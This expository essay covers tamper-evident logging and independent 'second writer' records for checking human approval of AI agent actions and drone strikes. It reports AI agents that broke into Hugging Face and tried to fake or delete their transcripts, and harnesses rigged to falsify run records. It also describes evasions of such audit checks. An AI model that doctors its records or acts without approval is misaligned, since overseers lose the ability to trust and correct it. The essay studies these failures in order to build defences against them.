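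The order of two anchors on a blockchain can also mislead, because, as Brömme points out, it may depend on fees, batching and delays. A firm could record an approval at 10:02:11 and the payment at 10:02:15, and the payment's anchor could still reach the blockchain first. Brömme proposes that the system number the events and include in each one a hash of the previous event before anchoring them. This preserves only the order that the firm's own system assigned.

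The firm can also show the earliest time a record could have been written by including something in it that nobody could have known before, such as the root printed in that morning's newspaper. If that evening's anchor covers the record, somebody wrote it that day. But the anchor would also cover an order that an officer invented that afternoon, so the gap between anchors has to be shorter than the time someone would need to notice a problem and invent an approval.

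### Different logs for different verifiers

A dishonest owner can also keep two logs and show them to different verifiers, which engineers call a *split view*. For example, a firm's two logs might share their first six entries, but entry 7 records that the manager approved a payment in one and that she refused it in the other. The firm shows the first log to its auditor and the second to a court. Both logs have valid inclusion proofs and are consistent with the checkpoint at six entries, so neither the auditor nor the court can detect the problem alone.

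If the auditor and the court compare their checkpoints, they will find two different roots for a log of seven entries. If the firm signed both checkpoints, the pair proves that it cheated. The difficulty is making sure somebody compares them.

A *certificate* is a file that tells a web browser which key belongs to a website. If a certification authority, a company that issues certificates, wrongly issues one for a bank's website, a criminal can impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency, the system that Laurie and colleagues specify, therefore puts certificates in public logs. A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed time stamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to its tree within a fixed period.

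*Monitors* download every new entry, recompute the root and look for certificates that the website's owner did not order. *Auditors* request inclusion and consistency proofs to check that promised entries are in the log and that earlier entries have not changed. If a log fails an audit, the data it signed is generally evidence of the failure.

Approvals would suit this arrangement fairly well. The finance manager knows which payments she approved, just as a bank knows which certificates it ordered, so she could regularly search the log for approvals in her name that she never gave. The log would need to let her find her own entries without making them public. Her search would be the best available check for forged approvals, but it would work only if she had time to do it and no reason to stay silent about what she found.

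Monitoring does not prevent a split view, in which the log shows the forged entry to the verifier but hides it from the manager. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing methods fail against a log that does this. Their specification does not include a remedy, so they say users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

A newer remedy is the *witness*, an outside organization that signs a log's checkpoint only if it is consistent with the last checkpoint it signed for that log. A witness needs to store only the latest checkpoint for each log, so the work takes few resources. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but preventing split views takes several.

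Valsorda's log uses three witnesses, and users accept a checkpoint signed by any two. One of the three belongs to Geomys, which also runs the log. A dishonest Geomys could therefore show one version to the first outside witness and a different version to the second, and sign both itself. Each version would then have two signatures, even though both outside witnesses were honest. If the log had five witnesses and required four signatures, any two sets of signers would share at least three witnesses, so Geomys would need three dishonest witnesses to do the same. However, the log would stall whenever two of the five were offline.

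Who runs the witnesses matters more than how many there are. Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians around the world hold 15 of its witness devices, but that one team, TrustFabric, is responsible for the whole network.

An owner can also try to hide the newest entries from a monitor by showing her an old checkpoint. Valsorda's first version allowed this, and the simplest fix was to check the times on the witnesses' signatures.

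### A false entry

A checkpoint with every signature shows that the log has not changed and that everyone sees the same log. It does not show that the entries were true when written, because witnesses do not check their contents.

Brömme wrote the proposal in response to a 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brömme reports that outside investigators found that the agents had tried to fake, edit or delete parts of their transcripts, with some limited success at faking records of the tools they had used. If OpenAI had anchored the transcripts outside the agents' reach, later edits and deletions would have been detectable, but the faked records would have been anchored along with the genuine ones.

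Kelsey acknowledged the same limit in the scheme he had designed with Schneier. Such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written," he wrote in a message that Travis H. (2006) quoted on a mailing list in *Interesting bit of a quote*.

Suppose the firm's server writes "10:02, manager approves €48,000 to account 7731" when the manager was asleep and the agent sent the money by itself. If the firm later learns that she was on a plane at 10:02, it cannot change the time in the log without being detected. But without such evidence, an auditor checking the log ten years later could miss the false entry, because the inclusion proof, the witnesses' signatures and the anchor would all be valid.

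## Who writes the record, and what it leaves out

A false entry at least gives an auditor something to check. If the agent had sent the €48,000 and the firm's server had recorded nothing, the log would have gone straight from the 09:14 approval to the 10:40 one. Every hash would still have matched, because hashes protect only recorded entries.

*Integrity* means that recorded entries have not changed since someone wrote them. *Completeness* means that the record contains every relevant event. Hash chains, signatures and outside checkpoints protect integrity but not completeness. Numbering the entries doesn't ensure completeness if the firm's own server assigns the numbers, because an event that never reaches the server gets no number.

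Financial auditors have long tested completeness separately. They trace outside sources, such as confirmations from third parties, into the company's books, because they can't find a missing transaction by reading the books alone. An approval record needs the same kind of outside source. A *second writer* is a party outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same events.

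A record can also list every event but leave out the details that would make it useful. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent calling a database but omits the query and the data returned. An approval log with the entry "10:02, manager approved a payment" has the same defect because it doesn't identify the payment.

### Three verdicts on one claim

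A firm that has fixed the four elements Zhao lists can no longer narrow its claim once it knows which emails lack approval. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. A claim that every action met the policy then gets one of three verdicts:

- *Supported*: the evidence shows that the records captured every action the claim covers, and each one complied.
- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
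- *Undecidable*: neither of these holds, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

A missing grant counts as a violation only if the grant log is complete for the period, because otherwise the grant may have been recorded in a part that was lost.

Zhao applies this to the narrowed claim about external emails with attachments in March, using invented records. The auditor may have the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, or the log of a mail gateway that every external email must pass through. The verdict depends on which of these the auditor has, and Zhao describes five states, A to E.

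In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It lets the agent email any domain and includes an approval step, but it contains no record of any email, so the auditor cannot tell whether the claim is true.

State B is the 10:02:15 email, for which all three logs are consistent. That email met the policy, but the claim about March remains unresolved until the auditor has matched all the other deliveries.

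In state C, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation that the user clicked in the agent's own interface, and the gateway logged the delivery. The authorization server's log has no grant for the email. If that log is complete, it contradicts the claim. The user may well have wanted to send the email, but the policy required a grant.

In State D, the agent's log records no grant for an email, and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The auditor cannot decide whether the email was a violation, and reporting one would be a mistake because the grant may have existed. The auditor should report the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

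In state E, the agent's log is signed and chained, and it passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. This email is also undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

The press email in state C is enough to refute the claim about March. Supporting the claim is much harder. If the gateway delivered 400 such emails, the auditor has to match all 400 to grants, and she needs a reason to believe it delivered no others.

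### Two possible worlds

Zhao proves that no way of reading the agent's log could avoid this. In one possible history of a month, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, and a person had approved both. In another history of the same month, the agent also sent email *c*, which nobody had approved, and left it out of its log.

The log contains *a* and *b* in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Signing the log or depositing checkpoints with an outsider doesn't help, because the missing email affects neither the signed entries nor their hashes. The gateway's log does help, because it contains *c*.

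The same argument applies to approvals. If only the agent records them, the records could be identical whether the manager approved a payment or the agent made the approval up. If an outside record of the approval omits something the policy requires, such as the recipient, the records could be identical whether or not the manager approved that recipient. So the auditor needs an outside record of what people approved as well as a complete outside list of emails.

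The proof assumes that the independent writer is accurate and that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents them. The second assumption is not always true of real software. Dropping it would not make support easier, since that only adds possible histories, but it could weaken a contradiction. In state C, the gateway shows that an email left the agent's account, but the evidence that the agent sent it comes from the agent's log. This is a minor worry, because firms seldom invent evidence against themselves.

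Zhao has not tested the method on real records, and its strict standard leaves out sampling, which ordinary audits rely on. A customer who wants to know whether the approval process generally works could reasonably accept a check of 50 deliveries chosen at random, but a rival state worried about a single unapproved strike could not. Even the customer's sample has to come from the gateway's log, because a sample of the agent's log can never include an email that is missing from it.

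### Testing readers against a second writer

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well anyone can check the records that AI agents leave. A program called a *harness* runs the agent, passes messages between the language model and its tools, and writes the record of the run.

In one study, a language model searched the source code of 16 agent frameworks for records that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. It found none, and neither did a second model from another company. Three of the harnesses kept a log to which they only added entries, and the other 13 did not. People checked some of the study's other ratings but not this one, and the 16 frameworks do not include closed-source products such as Claude Code.

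Dai and colleagues then gave one harness, aider, a hash chain over its own record and made it falsify that record while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a claim the model had never made, that all the tests had passed. The hash chain was valid on all 28 records.

Gaps can also be unintentional. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Tool calls were missing from the records of more than half of its 28 runs with one model, although those records looked orderly.

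To test whether a careful reader would notice that a record had been altered, Dai and colleagues took 115 records of coding tasks and altered a copy of each in one place, by removing, changing or adding an entry. They refined the alterations over five rounds, until a strong model given both versions side by side could not reliably pick the altered one. Each reader then judged records without seeing the other version.

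| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five clean records. Sonnet performed best at a tolerable false-alarm rate, though it would still protect poorly against false records. If 10 records in 1,000 were false, it would flag about 5 of them, along with about 50 of the 990 true ones.

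The people were volunteers who knew the researchers. Professional auditors might do better, but they would also be reading a single account with nothing to compare it with. The models were also too confident in their evidence. Sonnet classed 87% of the passages it cited as resting on more than the agent's own words, but only 69% did under the study's rule. For Gemini, the figures were 96% and 41%.

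In the study, a logging program outside the harness kept a second record, the *ledger*, of everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Dai and colleagues compared the ledger with the harness's record. An entry that was only in the ledger was an omission, and an entry that was only in the harness's record was an invention or an alteration.

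The comparison used rules fixed before the main test of 84 runs with GPT-5.5, and it caught 64 of 66 altered records. The check for invented or altered entries flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, and all 15 really lacked tool calls.

The researchers got that clean result after refining the check's exemptions on earlier records. The exemptions are needed because a harness legitimately writes some text that never passes through the logging program. On an earlier set of 115 clean records, the check for invented entries flagged 37 when it used only the exemptions named in advance, and one after the researchers read the records and added more. A firm that installs a second writer should expect false alarms until it has worked out the exemptions for its own software.

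Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to get false entries past the check. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record succeeded, because the check tested only whether the sentence had ever occurred. They then let each ledger entry match only one entry in the record, much as a bank accepts each nonce only once. The repaired check stopped all 50 attempts in the next round.

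These runs contained no human approvals because the researchers had answered the confirmation prompts in advance. The study shows that an outside record can expose a false account of what an agent did. To show that a person approved the action, a firm also needs a second writer to record the approvals.

### What makes a second writer independent

For payments, the bank can be the second writer for the actions, and an authorization server can do the same for the approvals. The auditor then *reconciles* the two records, matching them one by one in both directions. If the bank made 212 payments in March and the server has grants for only 211 of them, the firm's claim is false, as long as the server's log is complete. A grant without a payment may be harmless, as when the supplier withdrew the invoice, or it may mean that the money went out through an account the auditor doesn't know about.

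A second record also protects honest people. When Britain's Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches, they had little evidence to counter the faulty accounts from its Horizon computer system.

The audited party must not be able to change the second record. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) also reports that agents tried to alter transcripts in the Hugging Face incident, which is a good reason to keep the second record out of an agent's reach. In the main test by Dai and colleagues, each run took place in an isolated network whose only exit was the logging program, and no attempt to bypass it succeeded.

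The second writer must also observe the event itself instead of copying what the agent reports. Dai and colleagues showed why with a harness that changed every failed test result to a pass before the model saw it. The false result therefore entered the ledger of messages, and a model that read the ledger accepted it. The part of the ledger that logged processes had recorded the test program's real exit code, which revealed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. Similarly, a mail gateway that logs "approved by the manager" because the agent put those words in the message only repeats the agent's claim.

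How independent the second writer must be depends on whom the verifier distrusts. In Zhao's example, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the gateway log. That is enough to catch a misbehaving agent or a careless project team, but a court that suspects the firm's directors would want more, since the directors could give orders to both departments. Dai and colleagues had the same problem, because whoever ran their test system could have rewritten the ledger. They therefore retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the main test, and all of them matched the ledger's exactly.

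*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes making every service an agent uses a second writer of the record. The bank would sign a receipt for each request with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Figuera's prototype took about half a millisecond to create a receipt, so speed is not an obstacle. But services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera reports that none has adopted the protocol. A receipt also shows only what the agent asked the bank to do, so the owner would still have to match it to a grant.

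### Collusion and bypass

A second writer that helps the audited party lie is worse than none, because it makes the lie more convincing. Figuera concedes that nobody can detect a false receipt by examining it alone. The best protection is more records. A real payment also appears in the books of the supplier and the supplier's bank, so a firm that invents one needs their help too.

In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about systems in which many agents work together. They propose recorders, outside the agents' reach, that number every message on each monitored channel. If someone deletes message 42, the gap shows as soon as message 43 arrives. But a dishonest recorder could leave a message out before numbering it. Sardianos and colleagues say no design can defeat such a recorder within a single organization's control, and that at best its record will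 contradict one that another organization keeps.

The more ordinary danger is that an action bypasses the second writer. A mail gateway has no record of a document that the agent uploaded to a file-sharing site, and the bank has no record of a payment from an account elsewhere. Under Figuera's protocol, an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, so its owner cannot tell it from an agent that did nothing. A record can therefore be complete only for certain channels. A firm can show that a person approved every payment from a given account, but to show that a person approved every payment, it also has to show that there is no other way to pay.

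Sardianos and colleagues want the organization to sign and publish a list of the channels it does and doesn't monitor before the system starts. A court could then distinguish evidence the organization never promised to collect from evidence that has gone missing. The list would not cover channels the organization doesn't know about or chooses not to mention.

Receipts can also exist without reaching the person who needs them. If a log holds twenty receipts and its operator returns only ten, those ten will still pass every check. Figuera suggests that the operator sign a statement that the returned set is complete, that owners download the whole log and search it themselves, or that services send receipts to several logs. Downloading the log fully prevents a dishonest operator from hiding receipts in it, but it takes a lot of resources.

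### What it costs in privacy

A second writer has to see what it records, so private information can leak from it too. The ledger in the *Hearsay* study contained every message between the harness and the model. If the agent had been reading medical files instead of code, those files would have been in the ledger too. As the researchers stored it, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it was used to check.

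Most verifiers need much less than this. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on who can see them and for how long. The email policy would need only the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time and the sending account. Brömme recommends hashes for outsiders, and these are often enough, but a firm that deletes the underlying records on schedule may also lose its proof.

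Encryption also leaves some things visible. In Figuera's protocol, anyone who reads the public log can see a code derived from the agent's access token and which service signed each receipt. An outsider who cannot read the receipts could therefore still count how often one agent used a particular bank or clinic.

Approvers also lose some privacy. A record precise enough to show that the finance manager approved each payment also shows how long she took over it and which evenings she worked. Those details may help an investigator judge whether she really considered a payment, but her employer could also use them to rank her against faster colleagues. If she knows that, she may approve more quickly and check less.

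## Recorders that show afterwards whether a person ordered a strike

Armies won't let outsiders watch their strikes, so under the scheme that Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013, the army keeps the full recording of each strike and a treaty organization collects only the time and a hash of the recording. If a dispute arises later, the army hands over the recording and the organization checks it against the hash.

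Gubrud (2014) argued in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that it may be possible to check whether an accountable person decided on each use of force, even if checking for autonomous weapons themselves is impractical.

### What the console and the weapon record

The control station records the video and other data on the operator's screen. Another camera films the console from her viewpoint, including her hands on the controls. The console also stores the commands it receives and the identity codes from the operator's and the commander's keys.

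Gubrud and Altmann want the operator to perform an affirmative act, which might have to be two acts, one to select the target whenever the screen shows several candidates and another to start the attack. A treaty might also ban control through a brain-computer interface, with which the operator would make no movement to film.

A device on board the drone also records the time when a missile launches or a gun fires. It could detect this independently, rely on a signal from the weapon, or do both. Independent detection is better evidence, because the signal may come from the software under suspicion.

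In his 2024 restatement, Altmann calls the recorders that hold the full data "black boxes". They stay under national control, and each has a glass box next to it for the hashes and times. The hash of the console recording and the time of the attack command together form a *use-of-force identifier*. Altmann's version of the identifier adds the hash and time from the weapon.

Inspectors from the treaty organization would visit periodically to download the identifiers and check that the glass boxes work. For more frequent access, the state could copy the identifiers to a national server, and the organization could download them from there. A thief who broke into the organization's database could learn from the time stamps how many strikes an army had made and when, so Gubrud and Altmann aren't quite right that the thief would find "only strings of gibberish".

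### One strike, step by step

The drone strike from the first section might leave these records, with invented times and a shortened hash:

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:01:30 | The operator selects the truck | The console is already recording |
| 14:02:07 | She presses the trigger | The console's glass box notes the time |
| 14:02:09 | The drone fires | The drone's glass box notes the time and a hash of the drone's data |
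| 14:02:12 | The console recording ends | The console's glass box stores its hash, 7c1e |
| 14:02:13 | The console sends "7c1e, 14:02:07" to the drone | The drone's glass box stores this identifier |

Six weeks later, an inspector downloads the identifier from both boxes. Nine months after the strike, a neighbouring state alleges that the drone chose the truck by itself, and the treaty organization asks for the recording. Altmann expects such delays to last months, but probably not much more than a year, which is long enough that the recording no longer matters to the fighting.

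The inspector hashes the recording and gets 7c1e, which matches the stored hash, so nobody has edited the recording since the glass box stored that hash. She checks the drone's data in the same way. Matching hashes don't show whether a person ordered the strike, so she watches the video for a hand pressing the trigger at 14:02:07, checks whose keys were in the console, and compares the truck on the screen with the one that burned.

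### Two clocks

The drone can only receive the identifier after it has fired, because the hash covers the trigger press and, in Altmann's version, a short period after it. The identifier in the drone's box therefore shows that the drone was in contact with that console at about the time of the strike, but not that it waited for the command. To check that, the inspector has to compare 14:02:07 on the console's clock with 14:02:09 on the drone's.

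Suppose the drone had picked the truck itself and fired at 14:02:05, and the operator pressed the trigger two seconds later to create a record. If the drone's clock was four seconds fast, its glass box would log the strike at 14:02:09, exactly as in the honest case. If the clock was instead three seconds slow, an honest strike would appear to have happened at 14:02:06, one second before the order. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by a second or so a day, so someone would have to synchronize the boxes before each mission, using a time source that the army cannot adjust.

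It would be better to time both events on one clock. The console could first send a short signed command, and the drone's glass box could record when the command arrived and when the drone fired.

A drone that cannot fire without a signed command would be better still. A lock on its release mechanism would open only for a command that names this drone and this target and includes a random number the drone has just issued. The lock would keep the command as evidence, and the inspector would not need to compare clocks, because the drone could not have fired before receiving the command. Gubrud and Altmann come close to this idea when they mention "handshaking" between the operator and the weapon to confirm an order, but they don't explain how a drone in flight would check the operator's key.

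The lock has two weaknesses. Inspectors would have to examine the weapon itself to convince the rival that the lock works and that no second wire bypasses it. The army could also give the operator's signing key to the drone's computer, which would then sign its own orders. The main evidence against that is the camera pointed at the operator's hands, so the lock would still need the recordings.

### Checking sixty strikes

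The treaty organization can't watch every recording. Altmann suggests that it choose strikes to check at random or in response to specific doubts, and Gubrud mentions a possible quota of random checks alongside inquiries into suspicious events.

Suppose that 5% of an army's registered strikes lacked human control. A strike chosen at random then has a 95% chance of being a proper one, and the chance that 60 random strikes are all proper is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times. The chance of including at least one violation is therefore

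1 − (0.95)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954

or about 95%. The total number of strikes hardly matters, so 60 checks are almost as good for an army that made 100,000 strikes as for one that made 2,000. The share of violations matters a great deal:

| Share of strikes without human control | Chance that 60 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
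| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

Random checks would probably expose an army that routinely used autonomous attack, but they would often miss one that used it rarely. If one of an army's 500 strikes was autonomous, 60 checks would have a 12% chance of including it. This would not reassure a rival that feared a single surprise attack on its air defences. Gubrud and Altmann claim only that their whole package of measures would be sufficient for weapons aimed at people and nonstrategic targets, and say that strategic threats may need stronger measures.

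The calculation assumes that the army registered every strike, because the organization can choose only from the identifiers it holds. It also assumes that an inspector who sees a violation will recognize it. If staged footage fooled inspectors half the time, the 95% would fall to 78%. If it fooled them nine times out of ten, it would fall to 26%.

War destroys buildings and disks, so even an honest army will lose some recordings. But if the treaty excuses every loss, a dishonest army can destroy the recordings of its autonomous strikes and report them lost. The organization should therefore treat a missing recording as a failed check unless the army can show what happened to it. It should also randomly choose which strikes to check only after it has received the identifiers, so that the army cannot prepare good recordings for the chosen strikes alone.

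### Weapons that destroy themselves

Many drones explode on their target, so inspectors cannot download data from them afterwards. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station before it hits. The station would then compute and store both hashes.

This gives up much of the value of having two records, because the army now makes both in the same place. The army could also feed the station images from a simulator. A sealed chip on the drone could sign the data before sending it, using a key that the station doesn't have. Inspectors would then have to register and seal a chip for every drone, and Kallenborn reports that Ukraine and Russia have each built and fielded more than a million drones. Altmann expects the recorders to cost a negligible amount compared with the weapons. That is plausible for a large reusable drone, but much less so for a cheap one that flies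 once. He acknowledges that the rules for self-destructing weapons still have to be devised.

An operator may select a truck and let the drone steer itself into it for the last few seconds, which engineers call automatic terminal guidance. Kallenborn notes that a person can still select the targets for a drone with this feature. Gubrud and Altmann would let a treaty exclude heat-seeking missiles as merely "automatic".

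A person chose the truck, but the drone's software may mistake another vehicle for it during the flight. Altmann's console recording ends shortly after the attack command, so it could show a truck when the drone hit a bus. The recording should continue until the drone's picture disappears. A treaty could also limit how long or how far a drone may fly by itself after the selection. Without such a limit, the approval starts to resemble that of the officer who approved an attack on any radar in the valley.

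### Jammed links

Suppose the enemy jams the radio link at 14:02:10, just after the drone fires. The identifier never reaches the drone, so its glass box records a launch without a matching order, even though the operator did everything correctly. An autonomous launch would leave the same entry in the drone's box, so any army accused of a violation could blame jamming.

The console's box would still hold the identifier, which helps, but the army could have created that identifier to cover up an autonomous launch. The drone could also log its signal strength in its hashed data. The enemy knows when and where it was jamming, but it has little reason to share that information.

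A lock that needs a signed command avoids most of this trouble. The drone keeps the order if the link fails after the command arrives, but it can't fire if the link fails earlier. Commanders would object to that restriction, since many want autonomy so that a drone can keep fighting after it loses contact.

### Swarms

A swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years ago, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). People had selected the area, and the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said.

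Gubrud and Altmann require a human decision for each use of force. An honest recording that showed people choosing an area and launching drones, but not selecting the individual attacks, would therefore be enough to establish a violation.

The army would need ten selections to hide the violation. A single operator could click on ten boxes in twenty seconds and produce ten valid identifiers, two seconds apart. The time stamps would show the short intervals, but inspectors would still have to judge whether two seconds was enough time to make a decision.

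### Undeclared weapons

The scheme requires states to register every remotely operated weapon, but an army could hide a second, unregistered fleet without glass boxes. Attacks by that fleet would leave no identifiers, so they could not appear in any sample of registered strikes.

Altmann proposes other ways to look for such fleets. States could exchange photographs and sizes of their remotely controlled weapons, much as they once exchanged photographs of tanks. Inspectors could visit bases, watch military exercises, collect witness accounts and search the internet.

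Registration would also make wreckage easier to interpret. If investigators found an armed drone with no glass box, the drone would violate the treaty whatever its software did. But the enemy often reaches the wreck first and could remove the box, so a neutral inspector would need to see the wreck where it fell.

Gubrud and Altmann would allow some automatic defences against incoming missiles and shells, under human supervision, because people react too slowly to stop them. A state could also exploit this exemption by declaring a weapon defensive and later using it to attack. Gubrud and Altmann want each use of these exempt weapons to leave a record too, which would help expose such misuse if the record also showed what the weapon had fired at.

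### Staged footage

A dishonest army could fake human approval without editing the video. The drone could select the truck and send its choice to the console, where a soldier with valid keys presses the trigger whenever a light flashes. The camera would film real hands, the identity codes would be correct, and the command would come before the launch. The hash would also match, because the recording is unaltered even though the approval it shows was staged.

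An inspector might become suspicious if an operator never refused a target. But the glass box creates an identifier only for an attack, so refusals are missing from the record. A treaty could require armies to also record the targets that operators rejected, and inspectors could then sample those.

With this kind of staging, each strike still needs a soldier, a working radio link and enough time for a person to react, so the army loses most of the speed and resistance to jamming that made autonomy attractive. The staging would mainly reduce the need for trained judgement.

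An army that fires at machine speed and fabricates the order afterwards keeps the advantages of speed, but it has to defeat a clock or a glass box recorder. If it can insert entries into the recorder, it has until the next inspection to film an operator convincingly giving the order. Inspections every six weeks would leave plenty of time for this, but daily downloads of the records would leave only a day.

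Altmann admits that researchers still need to study cheating and the defences against it systematically. This gap is serious because the scheme is meant to convince rivals who expect each other to cheat.

### Evidence the attacker does not control

Kallenborn would rely on evidence that outsiders can collect without the attacker's help. One source is reaction speed, which a rival with suitable sensors can measure. Suppose a truck leaves a tree line and a drone fires at it half a second later. If the radio link takes a second to carry the video to the operator, she could not have ordered the shot. A slow reaction does not prove that a person ordered the strike, because a programmer can add a delay, but an army that adds one gives up the advantage of speed.

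The number of drones can also suggest whether people ordered the strikes. Suppose 200 drones attack separate moving targets within a minute, and an operator can choose four targets a minute. The army would need 50 operators, and a rival might know that it has only ten. Kallenborn cautions that drones following GPS routes programmed in advance can also attack in large numbers. Drones that change their behaviour in response to events are more suspicious. Altmann suggests that inspectors ask for records when a swarm splits into more independent groups than an army could plausibly control.

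Recovered drones can be the strongest evidence of whether a person ordered a strike. Help Net Security's opinion article *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting, describes a Russian drone that hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage said the drone contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer chip that is good at image recognition. The article says the drone could operate without components for remote piloting. People had programmed it to fly to the area, and its AI reportedly chose what to hit.

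The chip alone proves little, because it is a commercial part that could also provide terminal guidance for a target a person had selected. The lack of remote-piloting components matters much more. Kallenborn considers an apparent inability to receive remote input strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously. The investigators' country was at war with the one they were accusing, so the findings would be more persuasive if a neutral laboratory had examined the drone.

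A glass box would have added little in that case. It is most useful for a drone with a radio, a camera and an AI chip, because the wreckage of such a drone does not show whether a person selected the target. Military drones can also be hard to examine. Kallenborn notes that they may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and that investigators lack reference copies of the software, which they often have for commercial models.

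A drone's records are stronger evidence when they can be checked against those of the country under attack, which knows when and where it was hit. The treaty organization could look for an identifier for each strike that country reports. If there is none, the strike probably came from an unregistered weapon. The country's own time for the strike would also show whether the drone's clock was wrong.

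Time stamps alone are not enough to match the lists. An army that makes 2,000 strikes a day makes one every 43 seconds on average, so almost any reported time will be close to some identifier's time stamp. The army could then answer a complaint about an undeclared drone with the recording of a different strike. Gubrud mentions that the records could perhaps be tied to places as well as times, which would make such a substitution much harder. Without locations in the records, investigators would have to compare the video with pictures of the damage.

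A captured drone could also help its owner. If its glass box contains the console's identifier, the captor can't easily claim that the drone had no contact with an operator.

### Why a flight recorder is an easier problem

Airliners carry recorders that store flight data and cockpit sound, and investigators recover them after a crash. Hardly anyone wants a flight recorder to fail, because the airline and the manufacturer need to know what went wrong to prevent another crash. Engineers therefore design the recorder to withstand fire, impact and seawater. An army's recorder would do a similar job under much worse conditions, because more people would want it to fail.

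A glass box has to resist tampering by the army that owns it. An army that breaks the treaty benefits if the box fails on the day of the violation, and it controls the hangar where the box is installed and the technicians who work there. This is why Gubrud and Altmann make the design open and have inspectors check the boxes.

An air crash is also hard to miss, so investigators know to look for a recorder, but a strike in a remote area may leave nobody to report it. Unlike a flight recorder, which contains the data itself, a glass box contains only a hash, so an army that loses its recording can no longer use the box to prove anything.

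Aviation regulators limit how long an airliner may fly with a faulty recorder. A weapons treaty could be stricter and forbid armed drones from taking off without a working recorder.

### From a sketch to a trial

Gubrud and Altmann called their 2013 design a conceptual sketch. In 2024 Altmann wrote that it still had to be developed and tested. He suggested starting with simulations of the glass boxes and their communications. States would then have to cooperate on hardware tests, as Britain and Norway did when they studied how to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads.

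Official drafts have moved only slightly in this direction. The December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS does not mention recorders. The July 2026 draft requires traceability, but the ICRC describes this requirement as concerning how autonomous weapons operate, so it would cover weapons that a state admits are autonomous. The glass box is instead for cases where a state says that people control its drones and a rival doesn't believe it.

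The November 2026 review conference agreed to two more years of talks, but any one country can also block a deal in those talks because they work by consensus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Altmann thinks the main obstacle is political will, and points out that states could begin without a treaty. Two rivals could deposit hashes of their strike recordings with an intermediary they both trust. If one of them later released a recording to answer an accusation, the intermediary could confirm that it was authentic.

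## Hardware attestation of the approval device

An army can give an operator's signing key to a computer, as a firm can with its finance manager's key. This is much harder if the key exists only inside one device that won't sign until someone touches it or enters a PIN. A device can show an outsider that it works this way through attestation, a signed statement about its identity and software. Brömme also suggests attestation as a control against a compromised logging program, which could otherwise anchor a false record.

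### How remote attestation works

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the IETF's general model. Suppose a treaty inspector wants to check from her office that a drone console is running version 4 of an approval program:

1. In the factory, the maker puts a secret attestation key in the console's chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate is the maker's *endorsement*.
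2. When the console starts, code in read-only memory hashes the next program, the bootloader, before running it. The bootloader does the same for the operating system, which can do the same for the approval program. Each hash is a *measurement*.
3. The inspector sends the console a random number.
4. The chip signs the measurements and the random number with its attestation key.
5. The inspector checks the endorsement, the signature and the number. She then compares the measurements with *reference values*, which are the hashes of software that somebody has already judged acceptable.

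If everything matches, a chip from this maker started this software. A program must not be able to alter its own measurement, because a malicious bootloader could then report the hash of an honest one.

The IETF model separates the party that examines the evidence from the party that relies on the result, although one body can do both jobs. This separation would suit rival states, because the treaty organization could examine the evidence and give the rival only a signed pass or fail. Armies would probably insist on this because, as Birkholz and colleagues warn, an attacker who learns that a device is running weak firmware can target attacks better.

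Even if nobody has attacked the chip, a pass does not prove that the console's running software is unchanged. The random number shows that the chip signed after the inspector sent the number, but the measurements may be much older. A console that started properly on Monday will still report Monday's measurements on Friday, even if an intruder changed the running program on Wednesday. Restarting the console produces fresh measurements. The machine that carries out the action can also ask for attestation. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that equipment in power grids and chemical plants could accept commands only from devices that pass, and a drone could follow the same rule.

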